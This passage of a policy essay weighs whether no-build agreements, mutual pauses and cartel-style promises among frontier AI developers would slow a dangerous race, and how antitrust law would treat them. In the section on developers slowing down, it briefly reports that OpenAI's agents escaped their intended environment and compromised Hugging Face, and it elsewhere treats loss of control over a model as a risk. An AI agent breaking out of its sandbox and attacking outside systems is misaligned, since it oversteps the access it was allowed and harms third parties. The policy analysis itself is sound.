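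With the same enmity and µ = 1, the formulas give a 56% chance of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. A no-build agreement removes one developer, and going from five teams to four only lowers the risk to 68%.

Having fewer teams can also increase the risk. At µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this version of the model, and a larger field is less likely to have a winner with low capability. The two risks are equal near µ = 3.8, at about 5%, so having fewer teams is worse only when the race is already fairly safe. If the teams know everybody's capability, or nobody's, removing a team never raises the risk.

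In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that decide how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab. So each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger.

When three labs are racing, each will wait another month only if the delay lowers the total danger by at least 0.083, on a scale where 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two labs, a reduction of 0.050 is enough. Two labs therefore put 11% of their computing power into research, compared with 50% for three labs, and take 28 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

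The table compares the chance of disaster in the two models. The figures for the older model are for the case where enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues, µ = 1 | Armstrong and colleagues, µ = 5 | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 3.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 1.6% | 75% |
| 4 | 68% | 1.3% | 81% |
| 5 | 72% | 1.3% | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves. A fifth lab makes no difference because four already put as much computing power into research as the model allows.

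Five AI developers signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. If those five are the whole field, one no-build agreement would not lower the risk in Gan's model and would lower it by four points in the older model at µ = 1. In Gan's model, the largest benefit comes from going from three developers to two, which would also leave customers with very little choice.

### Which developer leaves

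Those figures come from treating all the developers as equals, so they are the same whether the runner-up or a distant follower leaves. In the version of the 2013 model where everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, so it matters which developer leaves.

Suppose developers A, B and C have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. A leads B by 0.1, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. The risk stays at 80% if C drops out, but if B drops out, A's lead grows to 0.4, its safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%.

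A no-build agreement does the most for safety when B is close behind A, but that is also when customers lose the most from B's absence and A has the most reason to pay B not to build. An agreement with a distant follower would worry competition lawyers less but do very little for safety.

A developer that is far behind might drop out of the race without an agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal much like a no-build agreement, but between two states instead of two firms, in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. If ordinary AI advances aren't worth much, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without a deal. If they are worth more, a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked case, both sides accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind.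 At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather race than share.

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, drop that assumption. Two rival states can each deploy the best version of a technology they can build, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait. In one illustration, the best version carries an 11% risk of disaster at each attempt, and the weaker one carries a 1% risk. A state that is one step behind has only its crude best version, so it must accept the 11% risk if it wants to compete. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk.

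A race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie if the laggard hates losing and its crude model has a decent chance of winning. If the laggard minds losing less, or is too far behind, it waits, and the gap makes the race safer. The assumption that a developer can cause a disaster without winning seems closer to the truth for AI, because a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to do serious damage.

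*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players whose result, stated in the title, supports the idea of the dangerous laggard. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reused the game to test language models, describes the rules. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but raises their risk of a setback. After the fifth round, each further round has a 20% chance of ending the race, and the company in front at the end wins a prize. A setback hits only the company that took the risk, so the game doesn't show how players treat a danger they share.

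The effect of B leaving therefore depends partly on C. If C is hopelessly far behind, it can be ignored, but if it is close enough to gamble, it might become more reckless once A has pulled away. Selling C good access to A's models could help, even if C promises nothing in return, because losing the race would then be less bad for C.

It also matters whether B was more careful than A. Felstead reports that Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up". Under an ordinary no-build agreement, the firm with the most money to offer keeps building, whether or not it is the more careful one.

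### Whether a developer uses a bigger lead for safety

Economists have long disagreed about whether a firm without rivals works harder on new products. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has little reason to innovate, because its new product mostly replaces its own old one. If a monopolist earns 100 a year and its next model would raise that to 120, it gains only 20 by building the model.

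Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist can have more reason to innovate when a rival might do so first. Suppose B could build the next model first, leaving A and B with 35 each. A would gain 85 by getting there before B, but B would gain only 35 by getting there before A, so A has more reason to hurry. If B is the only serious threat, B's promise not to build cuts A's reward for speed from 85 to 20. If C could also build the next model first, the reward stays at 85 and the promise changes little. B loses its reason to improve frontier models, though it might put the effort into its products instead.

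Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in 2005 that British firms innovated more as competition increased up to a point, then less as it increased further. If frontier AI followed the same pattern, removing one developer from a very crowded field might speed the others up.

A developer that slows down might save the money instead of spending it on safety. Having only one rival also doesn't guarantee that a developer slows down. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. If the danger is high, the firms hold back to let safety catch up. If it is low, they race. In between, either can happen. Each firm's profits also grow with its own capability, so even a firm without a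 rival would have a reason to keep going. A firm that underestimated the danger would presumably race when it should hold back.

Better safety research can also encourage developers to take more risks. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard holds back if deploying its best version carries an 18% risk of disaster, but deploys it if the risk is 16%. When safety research becomes more productive in Gan's model, the labs speed up and lose between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

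Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms rush to deploy AI to be first, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experience. Removing the rival would end both the rush and the opportunity to learn.

There is little evidence from frontier developers themselves, but one episode shows that a developer can slow down even when it has as many rivals as before. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early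 September, so the accident apparently produced only part of the slowdown that less competition is supposed to produce.

### Where the money, chips and researchers go

A company that stops building frontier models still has customers, data centres and engineers. If those help the remaining developers go faster, the agreement may not slow the race much.

Microsoft's promise to OpenAI is the best example. While it lasted, Microsoft also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and sold its models. So the deal held back one potential developer while financing another that could race Google, whose lead had worried Microsoft's executives in 2019.

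Nobody can know what would have happened without Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. OpenAI might have found another investor, and Microsoft might have built its own models earlier. But Microsoft was barely a potential competitor in 2019, so its promise not to build frontier AI removed little competition at first, while its money helped OpenAI a lot. The deal probably made the race faster in those years. After 2023 the promise held Microsoft back more, because the company had acquired a strong team, but by then OpenAI was well established. The agreement also only delayed Microsoft, which had a large model of its own within a year of being released from the promise.

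Other firms' resources could spread in the same way. B's payments for access would help fund A's next training run. B could rent chips to a developer that is still racing, much as SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, although B would need to keep some if it ran A's model itself. Researchers who want to work on frontier models would probably leave B, much as most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft.

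In the earlier example, B's departure lowered the risk from 80% to 20% because C was a long way behind A. If C hires some of B's researchers and rents B's chips, its capability might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. A's lead then falls to 0.2 and its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60%. If C reaches 0.8, the risk is 80% again, so the agreement has not reduced it.

If everything goes to A instead, A's lead grows, which makes the race safer in the 2013 model. But A would also reach each new level of capability sooner. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, so A would know less about how to control each level when it got there. Whether the race becomes safer when B strengthens A therefore depends on whether safety comes mainly from having a lead or from having time.

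Gan's figures for two labs assume that the third lab's chips also leave the race, which makes a no-build agreement look better. Gan also models a lab that stays in the field but almost stops its capability research. Its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they devote to this research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all three labs slowed down by the same amount.

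*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so whatever one firm gives up goes to the others. In this model, fewer firms still means less risk, because each firm puts a smaller share of its resources into speed. However, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can invest in both safety and speed, but they make the outcome more dangerous when there are more firms.

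The two models also differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. In the Chicago account, they should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize for winning. If one of three equal labs slows down a little, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

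So B's promise may matter less than the contract's rules for B's resources. An agreement that only bans B from training large models would leave it free to rent all its chips to C. A contract written for safety would also need to restrict such rentals, and might require B to spend part of its savings on safety research. Microsoft's announced terms included neither provision.

### OpenAI's pledge to stop and assist

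OpenAI's 2018 charter avoids some of these problems. In it, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with a safety-minded project once that project comes close to AGI, and the charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Under a no-build agreement, the firm with the most to offer stays in the race. Under its charter, OpenAI would instead give way only to a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously. It would also put its resources into helping that leading project, so they would be less likely to strengthen a third developer. Armstrong and colleagues similarly recommend encouraging teams to merge.

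A developer that cares more about avoiding disaster than about winning can lose almost nothing by leaving the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in the 2013 model. Suppose there are five teams, with µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, and none yet knows its own capability. If a successful AI project is worth 1, each team can expect 0.167 when all five stay in the race. If one leaves, it can expect 0.160, and the remaining four can expect 0.200 each. A small payment would be enough to persuade the fifth team to leave, and any one of the others could afford it.

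In practice, the pledge has little effect on the race. OpenAI has never announced that another project met the condition, and the pledge would be hard to apply now. It has no test for whether a project is safety-conscious and gives no one outside OpenAI the job of deciding. It also doesn't cover ties, a serious gap when several developers release leading models within months of each other. OpenAI now has investors with large stakes in its success, so its enmity, in the model's sense, has probably risen since 2018.

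### What a smaller field costs

A smaller field could be a safety risk, and the race models mostly leave this out. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of missing a serious flaw in its model. If three developers each serve a third of the customers, the chance that every customer has a flawed model is 0.1%, compared with 10% if one developer serves them all. The average number of customers affected is the same, but with one developer a flaw affects all of them, and they have no other model to switch to.

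The calculation is different for a flaw that could harm the whole world, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. The chance that at least one developer misses such a flaw is 27% with three developers and 10% with one. A no-build agreement leaves fewer developers and moves B's customers to A's model, so it reduces the risk of accidents that spread to everyone but increases the risk from failures that stay with the users of one model.

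Sharing research could make this worse. If B's products and the remaining developers' models all draw on A's methods, their failures are less likely to be independent. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to rush out their AI when their systems are alike.

Independent developers also check each other. A company that trains large models can judge whether another company's safety claims are plausible. Microsoft's comparison of its own base model with OpenAI's suggests that it could do this. An employee who objects to one developer's practices can do the same work at another. Regulators can ask why one company skipped a precaution that another took. If B agreed not to build, it would become less able to check A as its researchers left or lost touch with the latest methods.

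B would also have less influence as a customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to several firms, where both sides can invest in safety. The provider and each firm bargain over the fee, and the result depends on how each would do without the deal. B would do worse without a deal with A because it has promised not to build its own model, so it would be less able to demand lower prices or better safety. A supplier may also end access for its own commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it cut off Windsurf, a coding startup.

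The political harm from having fewer developers is harder to estimate. If powerful AI gives its owner a large economic or military advantage, two or three companies could gain a great deal of influence over governments. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would also undermine liberal democracy, as well as raise the risks of war and loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the danger harder for the public to debate. A no-build agreement might ease the pressure to race, but it would also leave fewer companies in charge of the technology.

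Developers might be able to reduce the pressure to race without any of them dropping out. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. The chance of catastrophe would be 6%, compared with 53% in a race between two labs. But real developers would publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

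## How long such promises last

A no-build agreement can make the race safer only while B, the developer that promised not to build, keeps its promise. B has a reason to keep it only while the deal pays better than building, and building can become more profitable long before the contract runs out.

### When keeping a promise pays

Economists study such promises as repeated games, in which the same firms face the same choice year after year. Suppose B earns c a year under the deal. If B breaks its promise, it earns d in the first year, when it sells its own model and still has A's. A then ends the deal, and B earns n a year from then on. B cares less about next year's profit than this year's. If a profit of 100 next year is worth 90 to B today, B's weight on the next year is 0.9.

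B does better by keeping its promise if that weight is at least (d − c)/(d − n). Levenstein and Suslow's study of cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), gives a more general version of this condition.

For example, suppose the deal is worth 50 a year to B. Breaking it would bring in 80 in the first year, and competing with A would bring in 35 a year after that. B would gain 30 once and then lose 15 every year after that. The threshold is 30/45, or two thirds. At that weight, B's profits are worth 150 in today's terms whether it keeps the deal or breaks it.

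An ordinary company passes this test easily. A company that expects a 10% annual return on its money has a weight of about 0.91. Only a company that wanted more than 50% a year would break the promise.

The threshold depends on how much B could earn in open competition. It would rise to 0.86 if B hired researchers good enough to earn it 45 a year, and fall to 0.5 if its researchers left and it could earn only 20. So the promise is most secure once B has lost the ability to build, but by then it does little to slow the race.

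### What frontier AI changes

A chemical company can expect to sell much the same product in ten years, but an AI developer may expect the market to be settled long before then. Suppose B believes there is a 30% chance each year that some developer will gain a decisive lead, after which the deal no longer matters. B's weight on the next year then falls from 0.91 to 0.64, just below the threshold, so B breaks the promise. If breaking the promise might win B that lead, d is also higher. With d at 125, the threshold rises to 0.83.

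A promise that would last if B's managers expected a long race could collapse if they became convinced, even wrongly, that the race would be over in two years.

But B would find it hard to build a frontier model in secret, because a large training run lasts for months and needs a huge data centre, many chips, and researchers whom rivals know by name. If A noticed after six months instead of a year, B would keep its promise with a weight as low as 0.44. If A took two years to notice, B would need a weight of at least 0.82. B also earns nothing from a model that is still in training, so A could cut off B's access before B had gained anything.

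Research is harder to detect than construction. A company with methods as efficient as those Microsoft reported for MAI-Base-2 might reach the frontier with a training run that stays under an old cap.

### Whether a court would help

If the promise is lawful, A can sue and doesn't have to rely on B's patience. The prospect of paying damages reduces what B gains by breaking its word. In the example, damages of 30 would cancel the gain.

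Courts will not enforce an unlawful promise. Article 101 makes it void, and American judges will not order a firm to carry out an agreement that violates the Sherman Act. If B broke its promise, A's only remedy would be to stop supplying B. B could therefore use A's models for as long as they were useful, then start training its own and argue in court that the promise had never been valid.

Firms may not dare to write down the terms of an unlawful agreement, so they are more likely to fall out over what they agreed. American and European authorities also offer leniency to the first cartel member to confess, which gives each firm a reason to confess before the others do.

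Legality therefore matters even to people who care only about safety. A US court could well call the ten-year compute cap in variant 1 a naked restraint, and B could then abandon it at any time. Variant 2, in which A shares its weights and research, binds B for a shorter time but has a better chance of holding up, at least in the United States.

### How long cartels last

The best evidence on agreements that no court will enforce comes from cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of studies and found that the average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted for decades.

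Their later study covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Zhou reports in *Evaluating Leniency* that cartels in that sample lasted eight years on average. All these figures describe detected cartels, often detected because a prosecutor chose to pursue them. Nobody knows whether undetected cartels lasted longer.

Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating, which economists have mostly worried about, ended relatively few cartels. Cartels most often ended because new competitors entered the market or members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed. The risk of entry grew over time, because high prices attracted outsiders, who had longer to prepare.

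Their study of the 81 cartels also compares those that broke up with those that held together:

- A third of the cartels compensated members when sales differed from what they had agreed, and these were significantly less likely to break up.
- Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Retaliation may partly be a symptom, since a cartel in good health has nobody to punish.
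- Members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, but changes in market interest rates made no difference to otherwise stable cartels.
- After 1995, when authorities stepped up their pursuit of international cartels, the risk of a break-up from any cause rose.

A no-build agreement has some of the features that helped cartels last. B's access works as compensation, and A only has to check whether B has a frontier model, which is much easier than detecting a rival's secret discounts. But AI changes faster than most of the industries in these studies, so the firms would have to renegotiate more often. A developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may also be impatient, because lenders want their payments on time.

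### How Microsoft's promise ended

Microsoft's promise to OpenAI lasted about six years, close to the average for a cartel. The companies negotiated an end to it more than four years before it was due to expire, and Microsoft is not known to have broken it.

Microsoft was the party that wanted to be released from the promise. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft had been working on a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year, while also trying to extend its partnership with OpenAI. Much of that work must have happened while the promise was still in force. The cap limited the size of Microsoft's models but did not stop it from hiring researchers or buying chips.

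In the example's terms, Microsoft was raising n, the profit it could expect without the deal. A firm can do this without breaking its promise, but doing so makes the promise less stable each year. Microsoft gave up little by making the promise in 2019, but the promise lasted only 19 months after Suleyman's team arrived.

OpenAI released Microsoft from its promise and extended Microsoft's rights by two years in exchange for Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. If OpenAI had needed nothing from Microsoft, it might have held Microsoft to the promise until 2030. Anyone who relies on a no-build agreement for safety should therefore ask what the company that received the promise might later want from the company that made it, because the two can trade the promise away without the public having a say.

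A contract written for safety could make it harder to end the promise early, for example by requiring an independent body's approval. Neither company would have had much reason to propose such a clause in 2019.

### When the supplier cuts off access

The company supplying the models can also fail to keep its side of the bargain. Cursor, a coding tool, had used OpenAI's models for nearly four years when SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

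OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both businesses. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI canceled with the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days, and refused to supply its upcoming model, Astra, in the meantime.

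Cursor had an alternative to OpenAI's models because it already offered Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A firm that had promised not to build frontier models would have no such model of its own, and it could not train one in 76 days, since even Microsoft took almost a year to do so after its promise ended.

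OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026), the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now renamed Grok Build, adds Astra, and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams but gave no details.

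SpaceX did not announce any promise to stop developing Grok, so OpenAI now sells its best models to a direct competitor, with limits on how that competitor uses them. This makes it harder to argue that a developer needs a no-build promise from a buyer before it can safely sell access. The argument remains stronger for weights and research results, which a supplier cannot take back.

OpenAI has been on the other side of such a dispute. SQ Magazine reports that Anthropic had restricted OpenAI's access to Claude models over violations of Anthropic's terms of service. The Cursor dispute and Anthropic's decision to cut off the startup Windsurf both began when a customer became connected to a competitor, whereas the customer in a no-build agreement is a potential competitor from the start.

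B could protect itself by asking for enough notice to train a replacement, and for its promise to end as soon as its access does. Under Variant 2, B's promise instead continues for a year after the sharing stops. If A could stop sharing at will, it could leave B with neither A's research nor the right to do its own. The extra year should apply only if B leaves.

### Developers that never signed

A contract between A and B doesn't bind DeepSeek or any other developer that didn't sign it. If cartels usually end because new competitors enter the market, outsiders are probably a greater threat to a no-build agreement than secret training by B.

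Some AI developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. If B can build good products on a free model, it loses less when its deal with A collapses, so n rises and the promise becomes less stable. Cheap alternatives also push down the price A can charge, leaving A with less money to make the deal worthwhile for B.

Open weights also make the promise harder to word. B could train a published model further with a fraction of the compute used to train the original. A compute cap that counts only B's own training would not cover this, even if the result were close to the frontier. A ban on developing frontier models might cover it, but A and B would probably disagree about how much further training counts as development.

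If developers outside the agreement offer more good models, customers lose less when B stops building, and the agreement is easier to defend in court. But the agreement also does less to slow the race, because the remaining developers still have close rivals behind them.

A mutual pause is more exposed to outsiders than a no-build agreement, under which A keeps going and an outsider has to overtake it to lead. If all the leading developers stop, an outsider only has to catch up with models that are no longer improving. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so verifiably, and its conditions include the participation of several well-resourced developers in more than one country.

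The main attempt so far had no such conditions. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers not being confident that the others would follow.

### Checking that rivals have stopped

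In the simplest version of the cartel model, promises are also harder to keep when there are more signatories. A firm that cheats takes the whole industry's profit for one period, and no firm makes any profit after that. Two equal firms need to give next period's profit a weight of at least 0.5 to keep their promises, but five need at least 0.8, because each gets a smaller share for cooperating and would take the same profit by cheating.

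The most developed proposal for a mutual pause is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme of 2023, which works in five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop working on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and look for ways to make it safe.
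5. They resume work once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

These steps need far more checking than a no-build agreement, in which A only has to watch B. Somebody must confirm that each developer tested its models honestly and reported the failures, and decide which models are similar, including ones that no outsider has seen. Confirming that work has stopped is also difficult, because a busy data centre may be serving customers instead of training a model. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Five developers checking one another directly would need twenty separate checks.

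Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and Felstead considers how competition law would treat them. If public pressure is the only thing pushing each developer to pause, the legal risk is small, but there is no assurance that anyone will stop. A formal agreement gives more assurance, but a court might treat it as a naked agreement to restrict output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still keep another firm's product off the market.

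A pause works better if it includes firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties, but Felstead points out that these features also prove that an agreement exists. Many long-lived cartels also reported their sales to a trade association or an independent auditor, and Levenstein and Suslow found that those that relied on trade associations were less likely to collapse on their own. A judge would therefore have already seen shared auditors in cases where they helped firms raise prices.

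A mutual pause also lacks the simplest penalty in a no-build agreement, cutting off access. Its members don't supply one another with anything they could withhold, so their main response to cheating is to start building again, which ends the pause. They could copy the more successful cartels and compensate any developer that loses money by stopping, but a court would find it very hard to distinguish those payments from a cartel sharing its profits.

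Leading developers have struggled to agree on much less than this. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to an agreement on testing. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year to search each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would get access through an interface, but only to models already on sale, and would promise not to keep the other's data.

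The companies never completed the deal. According to a podcast's summary of the reporting, quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), it reached the contract stage and was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests two reasons lawyers might object. A tester could train its own model on the answers it collected, and a written warning from a rival would be damaging evidence if the developer released the model anyway and somebody was hurt. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability in that case "would be enormous". This liability gives developers a good reason to avoid being tested, but it also suggests that the tests would change their behaviour.

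OpenAI and Anthropic had each evaluated the other's public models before and published the results, which were mixed (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). So making a binding commitment to keep testing may be harder than the testing itself.

Even a signed contract would have done little to verify a pause, because it would have covered only models already on sale, whereas a pause depends on what developers are training in private. Either company could have passed every test while preparing a far more capable successor.

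AI companies may yet get a common auditor. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies want to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. This body might be able to run the tests in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But it could not tell one member whether the others had stopped unless it gained the power to inspect unreleased models and halt work on them.

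## Whether safety can justify an agreement that restricts competition

Customers or a competition authority could go to court over a no-build agreement or a mutual pause. The developers would probably answer that stopping made everyone safer. That defence has four premises:

1. Unrestrained competition to build frontier AI risks grave harm to people outside the industry.
2. The agreement reduces that risk.
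3. No less restrictive measure would do the job.
4. A court may count the reduction in risk in the agreement's favour.

Researchers can dispute how dangerous frontier AI is, and race models differ on how much an agreement would help. An American judge might never consider that evidence, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to weigh public benefits against lost competition.

### Engineers, dentists and college athletes

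Consulting engineers design bridges, buildings and factories, and a bad design can kill people. In 1964 their professional body, the National Society of Professional Engineers, adopted an ethics rule that barred members from quoting prices until a client had picked an engineer. An engineer whose client insisted on comparing prices had to withdraw from the job. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public.

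In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering work less safe. The trial judge struck down the ban without deciding whether that was true. The society wanted the courts to consider its evidence, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The justices called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and would not accept a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", so the society would have lost even if it had been right about the danger.

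Dentists made a similar argument in the 1980s. Dental insurers in Indiana asked for patients' x-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do, and the Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around the town of Anderson and about two thirds of the dentists around Lafayette. Insurers there had to pay for more expensive checks or stop checking. The federation argued that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

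In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order for the federation to stop. The Court did not apply the per se rule, but it still required "some countervailing procompetitive virtue", such as a more efficient service, and the federation had none. The Court rejected the argument about patient care for the same reason it had rejected the engineers' argument. Both assumed that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. The federation had no right to decide for its customers that they didn't need what they were asking for. Developers that agreed to withhold more capable models would be making much the same decision for their own customers.

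One passage is slightly more encouraging for developers. The justices noted that the federation had no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed any patient, and they did not decide whether concern for patients could ever justify such a rule. A developer with good evidence would cite this passage, though the justices had just called the argument legally flawed.

The federation also claimed to be following Indiana's policy. The justices replied that competitors can't collude to prevent a practice just because it is illegal, and that a state's policy protects their collusion only if the state actively supervises it. So a senator's speech in favour of a pause would not protect developers that agreed to one.

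The most recent of these cases is *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), in which college athletes challenged limits on what their colleges could give them. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) argued that fans like college sport partly because the players are amateurs. The trial judge accepted this, but found that the NCAA could keep college sport distinct without restricting benefits linked to education, such as scholarships for further study. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed.

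The NCAA had also asked for special treatment because of its social purpose. Law Week Colorado's *Unanimous Supreme Court Subjects College Sports Cartel to Antitrust Scrutiny* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as answering that the Court regularly refuses such requests from litigants who argue that their restraints serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition". *In unanimous ruling court agrees with athletes that NCAA violated antitrust laws* (2021) adds that Gorsuch expected some people to think the trial judge had undervalued the social benefits of amateur sport, but did not think it was the Court's job to settle that debate.

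Gorsuch's opinion does help developers with the third premise. Under it, businesses don't have to use "anything like the least restrictive means" of achieving a legitimate purpose. On this point, developers would only have to show that the plaintiff's alternative would not work about as well as their agreement.

In *NCAA v. Alston*, the justices left open whether a benefit to one group can excuse harm to another. The NCAA's rules hurt athletes and, at best, pleased fans, but the athletes had not objected to weighing one against the other. A Harvard Law Review comment on the case argues that earlier rulings forbid this weighing. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Court held that private groups can't give up competition in one part of the economy because they think this will increase it in a more important part. Safety is even harder to use as a justification, because it is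 not a benefit to competition in any market. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' views on safety cooperation, thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out weighing such benefits against competitive harm, and fears that accepting one would lead courts to accept many others.

### Dangerous competition and better products

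American courts are much more receptive when firms argue that a restriction improves a product or makes a market possible. Football teams can't play each other unless they agree on the size of the field and the number of players. For that reason, as Felstead explains, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), even though the association was limiting how many games colleges could sell to television. The limits still failed under the rule of reason, because they didn't make the games better or more widely available.

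A restriction can also help customers who cannot judge what they are buying. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court refused to condemn limits on dentists' advertising without a full analysis, because patients find it hard to check claims about discounts and quality. Few AI customers, similarly, can tell whether a model would help an intruder or ignore its instructions. If four developers agreed to run the same safety tests and publish the results, customers could compare the models and choose safer ones.

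An agreement not to sell any model that fails those tests would be harder to defend. It would raise the average quality of models on sale, but it would also remove some that customers would have chosen. Courts have still often allowed such standards, as long as the tests are objective and any firm can take them.

A no-build promise is even further from the safe cases, because no model gets better when B stops building. If A argues that having one fewer rival would give it time to make its own model safer, it is claiming that competition makes its model worse, as the engineers claimed about bridges. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his separate opinion in the college sports case that businesses can't escape liability for fixing wages by making low wages part of the definition of their product. Similarly, A and B probably couldn't escape liability by describing their product as AI from a less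 crowded field.

Safety is easier to use as a legal justification when the promise supports a joint project. If A and B in variant 2 use the weights and research that A shares to develop better tests or safeguards, the safer product is an ordinary benefit of their collaboration. They can then defend B's promise as an ancillary restraint without asking a judge to decide whether competition is dangerous.

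### What European law will count

European law is more open to public benefits because firms can cite them to claim an exemption under Article 101(3), as long as consumers get a fair share.

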